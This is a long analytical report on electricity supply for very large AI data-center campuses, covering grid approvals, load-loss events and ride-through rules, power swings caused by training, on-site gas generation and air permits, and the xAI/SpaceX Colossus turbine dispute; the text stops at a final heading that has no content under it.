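In the autumn of 2024, Entergy asked the Louisiana Public Service Commission for permission to build three gas plants of 754 MW each, or 2,262 MW in total. Two are beside the campus and the third is near New Orleans, in St. Charles Parish. Entergy put their cost at about $3.2 billion. The commission approved them by four votes to one on 20 August 2025, about ten months after the application. Entergy expects to have the first two running by the end of 2028 and the third in 2029. First power would therefore come about four years after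 the application, and construction would take up most of that time. Together, the three plants have more than four times as much capacity as all the new capacity that cleared PJM's July 2026 auction.

Most of the argument before the commission was about who would pay. Meta signed a 15-year contract, and its payments are meant to cover the cost of the plants during that time. But gas plants normally run for 30 years or more, so if Meta leaves in the 2040s, Entergy's other customers could be left paying for plants they don't need. Entergy answered that the plants would still be useful for other demand, and that Meta's contributions to the utility's fixed costs would benefit everyone in the meantime. The risk is real because nobody can know what a data center built in the 2020s will be worth in 2043. Other customers are also sharing the roughly $550 million cost of a 500 kV transmission line,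 on the grounds that it strengthens the regional grid. Meta is paying for the equipment that serves only its campus.

The first three plants can't support the 5 GW of IT power that Meta has announced. In March 2026, Entergy and Meta announced a second agreement for seven more gas plants totaling about 5,200 MW, along with about 240 miles of 500 kV lines and battery storage. The new plants would bring total gas capacity to about 7,460 MW. At the first phase's ratio of supply to IT power, 1.35, this could support about 5.5 GW of IT power. The new plants also needed the commission's approval. If they take as long as the first three, they will start coming into service around 2030.

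## Why can one very large load endanger the grid that feeds it?

A very large load can endanger a grid by disconnecting in a fraction of a second, which leaves the grid with too much power, or by rising and falling in a rhythm that makes power plants swing against each other. On the morning of 22 July 2026, about 3,800 MW of data centers in Virginia dropped off PJM's grid after a fault on a single line. The grid remained stable, but Hyperion at its announced size would be nearly twice as large as that lost load.

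### What happens when a gigawatt disappears

Grids store very little electricity, so power plants have to match demand from second to second. American grids run at 60 cycles per second (60 Hz), a frequency set by large generators that all turn in step. When demand suddenly falls, their turbines supply more power than customers take, and the surplus makes the generators speed up. The weight of the rotors slows this change, an effect that ERCOT's *Inertia* (2018) traces to the kinetic energy stored in them. The frequency at first rises at this rate:

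Hz per second = 60 × lost demand ÷ (2 × stored energy)

The 2 is there because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. If the rotors hold 150 gigawatt-seconds of energy, a plausible figure for Texas on a night of low demand, losing a gigawatt of load raises the frequency by 0.2 Hz in the first second. Automatic controls then reduce the power plants' output, but POWER Magazine points out that plants already running at their minimum can't go any lower. If the frequency keeps rising, some plants disconnect to protect their turbines, which can turn the surplus into a shortage.

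A sudden loss of load also raises voltage. Utilities often switch on banks of capacitors to offset the voltage drop on heavily loaded lines. When the load vanishes, that drop disappears, but the capacitors stay connected and can push the voltage too high until they are switched off.

Grid operators have always prepared for the sudden loss of a big power plant. They have much less experience with losing a similar amount of demand, according to NERC's *Incident Review*. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes the reliability standards that FERC approves and enforces.

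### Northern Virginia, 2024 to 2026

NERC's review covers the first big loss of data center load, at about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024. A lightning arrester, a device that protects a line from voltage surges, failed on a 230 kV line. Because most faults on overhead lines are brief, the line's controls tried to reconnect it three times from each end. The first attempt happened at both ends at once and the other two at different times, so the area had six faults in 82 seconds, including the original. The protective equipment worked correctly and cleared each fault in 42 to 66 milliseconds. During each fault, nearby voltage fell to between 25 and 40% of normal.

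Data centers have uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), which switch the computers to batteries when the voltage dips. Most battery systems return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But at some sites, the controls also count the dips and typically move the whole site to its backup system after three within a minute. The site then stays on backup until someone reconnects it by hand. In July 2024, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of load left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours. Some other sites used flywheels coupled to diesel engines, which also usually have to be reconnected by hand.

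In all, about 1,500 MW of load dropped off the grid. According to Willkie's *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026), it was spread over 60 connection points and 25 substations, an average of 25 MW per connection point. A gigawatt campus could cause a loss of similar size with one set of badly chosen settings.

The effect on the grid was mild. Frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle, and voltage reached 7% above normal before operators removed capacitor banks. NERC recommended that utilities require computer models of how large loads respond to faults, study how much load a fault could remove, and account for that risk when setting up automatic reconnection. It also wanted agreements limiting how fast large customers reconnect, because a gigawatt returning at once would also be a problem.

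The problem then grew faster than the rules for managing it. Dominion's zone again lost about 1,500 MW of load on 17 February 2025. In the July 2026 event, a mechanical failure took a 230 kV line out of service at 7:56 a.m., and 2,970 MW of data centers switched to backup power, according to PJM. This loss of load raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. Demand across PJM fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. The two losses total slightly more than this net drop, perhaps because some load had already returned.

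*Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) reported that the disturbance could be felt from Washington to Chicago. PJM cut generation and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, while the standard allows 30. It reported no significant effect on reliability. The second wave is still worrying, because it means one group of data centers can cause another to disconnect without any further fault on the grid.

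### How much load can Texas lose at once?

ERCOT's *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026) gives 3,200 MW as the largest sudden loss of load the ERCOT grid can take while keeping its frequency stable. This replaces the usually quoted figure of 2,600 MW, which ERCOT was using in October 2025 (ERCOT, 2025).

ERCOT deliberately made the original study pessimistic. It searched its records for the moment when its power plants had the least room to reduce output, which was 2:47 a.m. on 12 March 2024, and simulated load disconnecting and not returning. ERCOT told stakeholders in 2025 that batteries supplied 582 MW of the room to respond in that case, and it was already extending the work to newer grid conditions. Texas has added many batteries since, which may explain the higher threshold. The grid could probably survive a larger loss for most of the year, but operators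 have to plan for the hours when it has the least room to respond.

Stargate Abilene's full facility power of 1,176 MW is 37% of the threshold. A Texas campus as large as the one planned at Fairwater Wisconsin would reach 85 to 99% of it, and one the size of Hyperion, with 5 GW of IT power, would be more than double it. According to Henry's *Large Load Update*, 80 projects in the Texas queue in autumn 2025 were each expected to need more than a gigawatt. If any four of them tripped together, the lost load would exceed the threshold.

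Wisconsin and Louisiana belong to the Eastern Interconnection, the much larger grid that includes PJM, so the Texas figure doesn't apply there. That grid has now withstood a loss of 3,800 MW, though on a summer morning with plenty of generation running. A smaller loss could still cause local voltage problems.

In Texas, the threshold matters more for clusters of sites than for any single campus. ERCOT's *Final Ad Hoc Interim Voltage Ride-Through Assessment for Large Loads* (Cheng, 2026) found four groups of large loads that could each drop more than 3,200 MW after a fault if they used all their approved capacity. Two are in north and north-central Texas. All four still use less than the threshold. If one is about to exceed it, ERCOT may limit its consumption. New sites that add to such a risk can connect only under an operating limit.

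Experience in Texas has been less alarming so far. Willkie counts more than 25 incidents there, each with a loss of 100 to 450 MW. ERCOT attributes this partly to luck, because no recent fault of the most severe kind had hit a 345 kV line near many data centers. In its simulations of west Texas, such a fault removed 1,500 to 2,500 MW of the 3,055 MW of approved load.

### Why training makes power swing

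A campus can also disturb the grid while everything in it works normally, because training makes its power use rise and fall sharply. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia describe these swings in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025). Training divides each batch of data among thousands of chips. Each chip calculates how the model should change to do better on its share of the data, using close to its maximum power. The chips then have to combine their results before any of them can start the next batch. While they wait for the network, their power can fall nearly to idle. Saving a copy of the model causes similar pauses.

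Most other large customers run many machines that start and stop at different times, so their variations largely cancel out. The chips in a training job pause together, so their variations add up. On a campus with a gigawatt of facility power, the AI chips alone have a combined thermal design power of about 500 MW. If one job used them all and their power fell by two-thirds at each pause, demand would drop by more than 300 MW. If that drop happened within a second, it would be about a thousand times faster than SPP's limit of 20 MW a minute. Real swings should be smaller when several jobs share a campus or when part of it is used to answer users' requests.

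The timing of a load's power swings matters as well as their size, because swings at a grid's natural frequency can build up, much as well-timed pushes send a child on a swing higher. Choukse and colleagues measured power on racks of H100 chips during a large training job and found that most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 Hz. That range overlaps the frequencies at which parts of a grid can swing against each other, which are below 1 Hz for distant regions and about 1 to 2.5 Hz for neighboring generators. In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida set off such an oscillation with a disturbance of only about 200 MW, and the oscillation continued until the plant shut down.

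Long turbine shafts can also twist back and forth until the metal cracks. This happens at about 7 Hz and above, so the main frequency of the measured swings was too low to cause it. But a sudden drop in power also contains weaker, faster components, and future jobs may make power vary at different frequencies. A utility may therefore limit variations over a wide range, for example from 0.1 to 20 Hz.

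### What smoothing costs

The simplest remedy is to give the chips pointless work during the pauses. Choukse and colleagues built software called Firefly, which watches each chip and has it multiply matrices when its activity drops. Firefly slowed training by less than 5%, but it tied up ordinary processors to check the chips every millisecond, and a crash in the filler work could crash the training job.

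Nvidia's GB200 chips have built-in power smoothing. The operator sets how fast power may rise or fall and a floor below which it may not drop during a job. In a simulation with the floor at 90% of maximum power, the H100 job used 10.5% more energy. Power still varied by at least 20% because of short peaks above the nominal maximum, so a campus with 500 MW of chips could swing by 100 MW. The feature's lifetime is also limited and depends on how heavily the operator uses it.

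The third option is to store energy in batteries or capacitors, ideally in the racks. They charge during the pauses and discharge during the heavy work, so they waste little energy and can lower the site's peak demand. But they cost more and take up space, and smoothing the change in power when a whole job starts or ends would require very large ones. Choukse and colleagues recommend combining storage with controls on the chips, plus a monitoring system that can slow or disconnect equipment if power draw starts to swing at a dangerous frequency.

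Wasted electricity probably costs less than slower training. If a gigawatt campus draws 700 MW on average, an extra 10.5% costs about $32 million a year at $50 per megawatt-hour. The campus uses this extra energy when its load is below the peak, so it needn't take capacity away from other chips. A 5% slowdown would waste $1.6 billion of a campus that cost $32 billion. The chip controls may also slow training, but Choukse and colleagues don't say by how much.

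Engineers have since tried some of these ideas at a larger scale. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes filler software that runs all the time and draws up to 800 watts. Its developers rejected a version that would start only when needed, because it would have required too many changes to the training software and their power sensors were too slow to trigger it.

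Large batteries outside the racks can handle longer swings, and SpaceXAI already has some at Colossus. However, *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) calls designing good controls for them an open challenge, and constant charging and discharging wears the batteries out. To avoid that wear, *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes delaying the start of some jobs by a few seconds so that their peaks don't coincide. This has almost no downside, but it can't help when one job fills the campus.

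### The rules for staying connected

Most of the new rules concern **ride-through**, the ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance and return to normal use afterwards. Utility Dive reported that Texas's regulator approved a ride-through rule for large data centers in the summer of 2026. A site that switches to backup power during a voltage dip must restore at least 90% of its load within half a second after the voltage recovers, according to a June summary by ERCOT (2026). The rule exempts most existing sites and many sites due to connect soon.

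PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026) is tougher on older sites. It covers data centers of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kV or above, and most existing ones would have until November 2027 to comply. The September draft sets these minimum times:

| Voltage, as a share of normal | How long the site must stay connected |
|---|---|
| Above 120% | No requirement |
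| 110 to 120% | 1 second |
| 90 to 110% | Indefinitely |
| 80 to 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50 to 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| Below 50% | 0.25 seconds |

A site could use less power during a voltage dip but would have to return to 90% of its earlier level within two seconds of the voltage recovering. The draft also bans schemes that disconnect a site just because several dips have occurred. If the equipment needs such a scheme, the scheme must tolerate at least six dips in 90 seconds. The 2024 event had six dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 0.066 seconds, so a site that met these terms should have stayed connected throughout.

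National rules are further behind. On 4 May 2026, NERC issued its highest level of alert, listing seven "essential actions" for utilities and grid operators, after finding that most respondents to an earlier alert lacked adequate procedures for large loads. The actions are not mandatory and carry no penalties, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026).

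Six days before the July 2026 event, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ordered NERC to file a first set of binding standards by the end of the year. NERC and PJM both sent proposals to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). But NERC's first set won't include minimum ride-through times, which PJM expects in 2027.

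### A hard limit or an engineering cost?

Alan Cooper, who runs the power equipment company ON.energy, thinks the problem can be solved at a reasonable cost. In *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*, Cooper (2026) wrote in November that the first sites built to the Texas standard were about to come online, which he takes as proof that firm rules needn't slow development. He has an obvious commercial interest in such rules. However, wind and solar farms are a good precedent, since they also used to disconnect during minor faults until grid operators asked for different settings. Data centers already have batteries that can carry them through a dip, so part of the remedy is to change when they leave the grid and how they return.

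ERCOT (2026) found that new transmission would not be effective against most of the faults it tested, and that paying other resources to respond quickly would not solve the problem either. The remaining option is to change the data centers themselves, but the rule exempts most of the existing ones. A new campus with perfect equipment could therefore face limits because older data centers have used up most of the 3,200 MW.

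Ride-through also can't help a campus that loses its own lines or substation. If a Texas campus grew to draw more than 3,200 MW from the grid, its owner would have to split it among separate connections so that no single failure could remove that much load. This would cost more and take longer to build, but it uses ordinary equipment. For a new campus, grid stability therefore looks like an engineering cost, probably a small one next to the price of the chips. It is closer to a hard limit in places crowded with older data centers, at least until their owners replace or adjust the equipment.

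## Can a campus generate its own electricity?

A campus can generate all its own electricity, usually by burning natural gas. Colossus 2 grew to more than 900 MW of IT power this way before it connected to the grid. On-site plants will power about 3 GW of IT capacity in the United States by the end of 2026, according to *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). The paper, written for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on AI infrastructure, also reports another 75 GW of binding orders for generating equipment. A campus that builds its own plant can avoid years of waiting for a grid connection, but it needs turbines or engines, a gas pipeline and an air permit.

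### The options

A gas turbine compresses air, burns fuel in it, and sends the hot gas past blades that turn a generator. An **aeroderivative** turbine is a jet engine adapted for this work. Industrial turbines of similar size cost less to maintain but start more slowly. **Reciprocating engines** have pistons, like car engines. **Fuel cells** react natural gas with oxygen without burning it. A **combined-cycle** plant uses a turbine's hot exhaust to make steam for a second turbine, which yields 50 to 80% more electricity from the same fuel.

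Most of the figures for the first four options come from *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025). Its prices and delivery times date from December 2025, when both were rising.

| Option | Size of one unit | Efficiency | Delivery time | Cost per kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–60 MW | 33–40% | 18–36 months | $1,700–2,000 |
| Small industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | Slightly lower | 12–36 months | $1,500–1,800 |
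| Reciprocating engine | 3–20 MW | About 40% | 15–24 months | $1,700–2,000 |
| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | 49–57% | Weeks to install, once built | $3,000–4,000 |
| Large combined-cycle plant | 400 MW or more | Over 60% | After 2030 for new turbine orders | About $1,400 |
| Solar with batteries | Any | No fuel | 1–2 years to build | About $7,600 |
| Large nuclear reactor | About 1,100 MW | About 33% | 10 years or more | About $16,000 |

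The combined-cycle cost is Entergy's 2024 estimate for Hyperion's first three plants, divided by their capacity. A similar plant bought today would probably cost more. It is still the best choice for a utility that expects to run it for 30 years, but an AI company may prefer a less efficient generator that it can get sooner.

The solar figure is a rough estimate for a campus that draws a steady gigawatt. Panels in a sunny place produce about a quarter of their capacity on average, so the campus would need about 4,000 MW of them, covering nearly 40 square miles. It would also need about 14 GWh of batteries to get through a winter night. At $1,200 per kilowatt for panels and $200 per kilowatt-hour for batteries, the system would cost $7.6 billion, and the campus would still run short of power during a cloudy week. The best working example is a far smaller data center in Sparks, Nevada, which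 the developer Crusoe runs on 12 MW of solar panels and 63 MWh of used car batteries, with the grid as backup. Crusoe reported 99.2% availability over seven months, equivalent to 70 hours of downtime a year. The US grid averages 99.93%, or about six hours of downtime a year.

Nuclear plants take too long to build to power a campus this decade. The two newest large American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost about $35 billion for 2.2 GW and opened seven years late. Pandey and colleagues don't expect small reactors to add much within three years either.

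### How long is the wait for turbines?

In December 2025, the three biggest makers of large gas turbines (GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi) were taking orders for delivery in 2028 and 2029. By September 2026, turbine makers had no open slots until after 2030, according to Holbrook and colleagues. Data centers placed binding orders for about 20 GW of generating equipment of all kinds in the second quarter of 2026. GE Vernova plans to make 24 GW of gas turbines a year, which utilities around the world also want.

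Manufacturers have been slow to add factories because falling demand has hurt them before. GE shipped more than 60 GW of turbines in 2001, just before demand collapsed, and sales fell sharply again after 2016. Another bottleneck is the blades, which have to survive extreme heat and speed. Only four Western companies make most of them, for jet engines as well as power plants.

Buyers who can't wait may take over someone else's order. In one deal, the buyer paid 16% more than the original price for a delivery slot, or 46% more with all other costs included. Some orders are speculative, placed by buyers who have no data center to power, so equipment could become available if a few projects fail.

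Engines are easier to get than large turbines because many more companies can make them. SemiAnalysis counted 12 manufacturers with large orders for off-grid data centers in 2025 and 22 a year later. INNIO, which makes Jenbacher engines, plans to increase its annual production from 3.5 GW in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030. OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will run on more than 500 INNIO engines, each producing 4.25 MW. In June 2026, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues concluded that getting around the shortage of large turbines had been much easier than many people feared. The growth in engine orders supports this, although orders don't guarantee working power plants.

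### How many turbines does a gigawatt need?

Suppose a campus with 1 GW of facility power has no grid connection and buys 35 MW aeroderivative turbines. Assume each turbine spends 5% of its time in planned maintenance and, when not in maintenance, has a 3% chance of being broken at any given moment. These values are plausible for well-run machines, but real fleets vary.

- **Running:** 1,000 ÷ 35 = 28.6, so 29 turbines
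- **In maintenance:** 5% of the fleet, or 2 turbines
- **Spares for failures:** 5 turbines
- **Total:** 36 turbines, with a capacity of 1,260 MW

On average, only one of the 34 turbines outside maintenance is broken, but the campus needs five spares to cover the times when several are broken at once. With five spares, it falls short of full power only when six or more turbines are broken, about four hours a year. With four, it would fall short for about 25 hours a year. The US grid's average is six hours, so matching it takes seven more turbines than the load alone requires, at a cost of $420 million to $490 million.

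Hot weather increases the number of turbines needed because hot air is thinner, which reduces each turbine's output. If each lost a tenth of its output, the campus would need about 40 turbines instead of 36. The calculation also assumes that turbines fail independently. A broken gas pipeline could stop them all at once, and spare turbines would not help.

**Gas.** At 36% efficiency, a turbine burns about 9,480 British thermal units (Btu) of gas for each kilowatt-hour. A cubic foot of natural gas contains about 1,037 Btu, so running at full power for a day takes:

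1,000,000 kW × 24 hours × 9,480 ÷ 1,037 ≈ 220 million cubic feet

A real contract implies a similar figure of about 200 million cubic feet of gas a day per gigawatt. The pipeline company Energy Transfer agreed to supply 150 million cubic feet a day to the Nexus Hubbard campus in Texas. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that this is enough for about 750 MW of engines.

At $4 per million Btu, the turbines would burn about $330 million of gas a year. A combined-cycle plant with 60% efficiency would cut that by $130 million, but this saving is too small to justify leaving a finished campus idle while waiting for the more efficient plant.

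Energy Transfer is building a 36-inch gas pipeline to Hyperion's power plants that can carry a billion cubic feet a day. A pipe's capacity grows roughly with its diameter to the power of 2.5, so under similar conditions 220 million cubic feet a day would need a pipe about 20 inches wide. That is an ordinary size, and the cost is modest. A developer in Sweetwater, Texas, has budgeted $120 million for a 31-mile line.

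Getting approval for a gas pipeline can take longer than building it. Hyperion's 13-mile pipeline should take 19 months from federal application to first gas. A pipeline that stays within Texas needs fewer approvals, so developers there increasingly build their own. In New Mexico, the pipeline for OpenAI's Stargate campus was due to open on 15 August 2026, but it had no approved route by then. Its builder now aims for February 2027, and SemiAnalysis expects April or May.

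### Why an isolated campus has to overbuild

An isolated campus has to own every spare generator it might need, while a grid shares its spare power plants among millions of customers who rarely all need them at once. With a full grid connection, the 1 GW campus could manage with 29 turbines or fewer and draw on the grid whenever one broke.

A smaller grid connection provides less backup. Holbrook and colleagues describe a 1,000 MW data center with 1,200 MW of its own generation and the right to import 250 MW. This arrangement covers the loss of several turbines, but if the whole plant failed, the data center would have to shed 750 MW. Interruptible grid service is a cheap form of backup because the plant and the grid should seldom be short of power at the same time. Both might run short on a very hot day, though, when the turbines produce the least power and the grid is under the most strain.

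The size of the machines also affects how much spare capacity a campus needs. The Shackelford County campus will have 2.3 GW of engines for 1.4 GW of IT power, 64% more than its computers need. Most of the difference is for cooling, and only 10 to 17% is for redundancy. The 36 turbines in the example have 26% more capacity than the load. With hundreds of small engines, the number out of service stays close to its average, so the fleet needs proportionally fewer spares. However, more engines require more maintenance, and Pandey and colleagues estimate that a fleet of 500 would need about 40 services a week.

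An isolated campus also has to keep its own power supply steady. The power swings described in the previous section are harder to absorb with a few dozen turbines than with a whole grid. Turbines can follow slow changes, but their emissions rise sharply below about half of their rated output, so deep swings can violate an air permit. Batteries solve much of this problem, but their electronics limit the current they can deliver during a short circuit to 1.2 to 2 times normal, and fuel cells have the same limit. Turbines and engines can deliver 5 to 10 times normal, which helps circuit breakers detect the short circuit and cut it off. A campus without turbines or engines needs extra rotating machines to supply this current.

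Training can tolerate more interruptions than most uses of a data center because the job can restart from a saved copy of the model. An owner may therefore start without spare turbines and add a grid connection later, which Pandey and colleagues call **bridge power**. The turbines then become the backup, so the owner doesn't have to buy diesel generators.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how much redundancy existing projects have. *Dark Gigawatts*, by occamedge, proposes a basic test of whether a campus can lose its largest running unit at peak load and keep its computers on. None of the projects it surveyed disclosed enough to show whether they would pass.

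### How air permits limit a power plant

US regulators judge a plant by its **potential to emit**, the pollution it would produce in a year if it never stopped. For gas plants, the pollutants that matter most are carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides (NOx), which help form smog. A formula gives the NOx total in US tons:

tons per year = MW × 8,760 × grams per kWh ÷ 907

With good pollution controls, a plant might emit 0.1 grams per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a gigawatt of generating capacity would have the potential to emit 966 tons a year.

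A plant made up of simple gas turbines or engines counts as a **major source** if it emits 250 tons of any pollutant a year. The threshold for combined-cycle plants is 100 tons. The owner of a major source must install the best available pollution controls, model the effect on local air, and usually provide a year of monitoring data. Regulators are supposed to decide within a year of receiving a complete application. A plant of simple turbines that emits 0.1 grams per kilowatt-hour reaches 250 tons at 259 MW, about a quarter of what a gigawatt campus needs.

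The limits are much tighter where the air already fails a federal standard. In Dallas and Houston, the threshold is 25 tons, which the same turbines would reach at 26 MW. In northern Virginia and Phoenix, it is 100 tons, or about 104 MW. Above the threshold, the owner must achieve the lowest emission rate possible and pay other sources in the area to cut more than the turbines will emit. A gigawatt of turbines is far easier to permit in a rural county with clean air.

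An owner can avoid the major-source review by accepting a legal cap on the plant's hours or emissions. In November 2025, the developers of the Stargate campus in New Mexico, also called Project Jupiter, applied for two separate power plants, each just under the review's 250-ton threshold. One could have emitted 521 tons of NOx a year without a cap, and the developers requested a cap of 248.9. The state decided it couldn't enforce a cap that close to the threshold, so they lowered it to 245. After 7,155 public comments, they withdrew both applications and switched to fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons a year. In August 2026, the New Mexico Supreme Court halted the air permit proceeding for the fuel-cell design, and in September it refused to let the proceeding resume.

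Operators can also try to avoid permits by calling their equipment temporary. Federal rules exempt a portable engine from the permits for stationary sources if it stays at a site for less than 12 months. According to Holbrook and colleagues, this works for reciprocating engines but not for large turbines, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed the distinction in a January 2026 rule. Any turbine that burns at least 10 million Btu of fuel an hour falls under a federal emission standard. The 16.5 MW turbines that SpaceXAI used in Memphis burn roughly 16 times that much.

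### Colossus 1

Colossus 1 was the first big AI data center to start on rented generators. Utilities told Musk's company, then called xAI, that a grid connection would take years, so the company brought in truck-mounted gas engines and turbines. The first arrived in June 2024, and the computers started in September, according to *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects. The generators were not the only reason the site could be built in 122 days, but no grid connection could have been ready that quickly.

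The county issued a permit for 15 turbines. Aerial photographs showed 35 on the site at the peak. As grid power arrived, the company removed many of them, and by May 2026 Cleanview counted 12, with a total capacity of about 198 MW.

Reports differ on how much grid power the site uses. The local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, was supplying 150 MW in May 2025, and xAI had asked for another 150 MW. Cleanview concluded from satellite images that the second substation was finished and put the total at 300 MW. But in August 2026, the Memphis Commercial Appeal reported that the utility supplied less than 160 MW to xAI's two Memphis campuses combined. These reports could both be correct if the second substation was built but not yet fully in use.

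Colossus 1 also showed why turbines need batteries. Its power use jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. This strained the turbines' shafts, so the company installed 150 MW of Tesla Megapacks, which are batteries the size of shipping containers.

### Colossus 2

xAI put the power plant for its Colossus 2 data center in another state. The data center is in Memphis, a few hundred meters north of the Mississippi border. In July 2025, an xAI affiliate bought a former Duke Energy power station across the border in Southaven. Mississippi let it run trailer-mounted turbines for up to 12 months without an air permit.

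The table combines Epoch AI's estimates of IT power with Cleanview's turbine counts. The third column is based on an assumed facility power of 1.4 times IT power.

| Date | IT power | Facility power | Power supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 239 MW | 335 MW | 27 turbines, 495 MW (late 2025) |
| April 2026 | 490 MW | 686 MW | 46 turbines, about 1,000 MW (by May) |
| June 2026 | 946 MW | 1,324 MW | 59 turbines, about 1,300 MW (mid-May) |
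| November 2026 | 1,246 MW | 1,744 MW | Turbines and a new grid connection |

In June, the turbines had almost exactly enough capacity to run the campus at full power, with no spares. The campus could still work because its average use is below the maximum and batteries can cover short peaks. Its owner seems to have accepted that some computers might have to stop. By November, the facility's power needs would have exceeded the capacity of the turbines counted in May by more than 400 MW. The company may have added turbines after May, but the grid connection also arrived at about the time the campus needed more power.

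Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, reported that SpaceX was installing 5.9 GWh of batteries at Colossus 2, possibly the largest battery installation in the world. Once complete, the batteries could run the whole campus at full power for about three and a half hours. That is long enough to start a spare turbine, which takes 5 to 20 minutes, but not to repair a broken pipeline.

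SpaceX is also moving from renting turbines to owning them. Its S-1 filing disclosed a $2 billion purchase of mobile turbines, agreed in April 2026, and another $925 million of turbine orders through 2029. Musk also confirmed an order for five 380 MW turbines, 1,900 MW in total, from the Korean manufacturer Doosan. These are more efficient, but losing one would remove as much capacity as losing 11 of the turbines in the worked example, so they make more sense for a campus with a strong grid connection. The existing Southaven permit doesn't cover the Doosan model, so installing them there would require a new permit.

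On 29 November 2026, Musk posted that Colossus 2 was connecting to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) at "half a megavolt" and would get almost a gigawatt of additional power. Neither TVA nor the local utility had confirmed this as of that day, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). The only known approval was from August, when TVA's board approved a SpaceXAI affiliate's request for "more than 100 MW". TVA said then that the company would build the necessary lines and transformers itself.

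TVA has since announced that Colossus 2 is connected to its grid, according to a 2 December report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *马斯克宣布 SpaceX Colossus 2 数据中心接入美国最大公共电网，新增近 1 吉瓦供电* (2026), but the figure of almost a gigawatt still comes from Musk. A typical 500 kV line can carry that much, though the campus doesn't necessarily draw that much yet. The plan is for a dedicated gas plant to remain the main source of electricity while the grid's share gradually rises.

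### The dispute over Southaven

In March 2026, Mississippi's permit board unanimously approved a permanent plant at Southaven with 41 turbines and a total capacity of about 1,240 MW. That is less than Colossus 2 needs at its present size, so the permit limits how far the campus can grow without grid power or further approvals. By mid-May, the company had installed none of the permanent turbines and was still using the temporary ones. The first of these had arrived in the summer of 2025, so their 12 months were nearly over.

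The Southern Environmental Law Center appealed the permit in April. The board upheld it after a hearing on 9 and 10 November, according to *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026).

The NAACP, a civil rights organization, filed a separate lawsuit over the temporary turbines in April 2026, with lawyers from the Southern Environmental Law Center and Earthjustice. It alleges that the company ran turbines without the permits required by the Clean Air Act, including 27 between August and December 2025, according to Gizmodo. The plant allegedly emits more than 5,000 tons of NOx a year, 20 times the major-source threshold, and 47 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer (Tom's Hardware, *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*). In May, the NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut the turbines down. The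 company answered that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them.

The legal question is whether the turbines count as mobile. Mississippi's environment department treats them as exempt because they sit on trailers. The Southern Environmental Law Center argues that they are stationary under federal law because they can't move under their own power. On 30 October, Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the case and held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's plan for meeting federal air standards. Her reasoning removes one of xAI's main defenses, though according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), she has not decided whether the company broke the law.

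The federal government has taken xAI's side in the NAACP's pollution suit. In October, the judge let the Justice Department join the case but rejected its claim that it could end the suit on its own (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). The department also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the department has that power (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026). Southaven residents have filed a proposed class action over the plant's noise.

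The temporary exemption has already given SpaceXAI most of what it needed, because it let the company bring hundreds of megawatts of computers into service before the state issued a permit. A win for the NAACP would not undo those months of computing. Other developers may find the approach harder to copy, because they now have to consider the EPA's January rule and Judge Brown's opinion.

### Google's complex in the Texas Panhandle

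In June 2026, Google and the energy developer Intersect launched the Meitner Energy Center in the Texas Panhandle, where wind turbines, solar panels, batteries and gas generators with a combined capacity of over a gigawatt will supply a data center (Patel, 2026, *Google Launches 1-GW-Plus Co-Located Data Center and Generation Complex*). Holbrook and colleagues report that Google is also installing 930 MW of off-grid aeroderivative turbines in Armstrong County, also in the Panhandle. The two may be parts of the same project.

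Wind often blows at night, so together with solar it can cover more of the day than either can alone. If the two supplied half of a campus's energy over a year, its gas turbines would burn about half as much fuel and pollute less. But on a windless winter evening, the gas turbines might have to supply the whole campus once the batteries ran out. The campus would therefore need nearly as many of them as one that relied on gas alone.

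The benefit for permits could be larger. At the emission rate used above, 930 MW of turbines running nonstop would emit about 900 tons of NOx a year. To stay under 250 tons, they could produce no more than 28% of their maximum yearly output. A campus that relies on gas alone couldn't accept such a cap, but one with plenty of wind and solar power and storage might. Google's approach requires much more land and construction than Colossus, and only makes sense where the wind and sun are good.

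### Does on-site power remove the grid limit?

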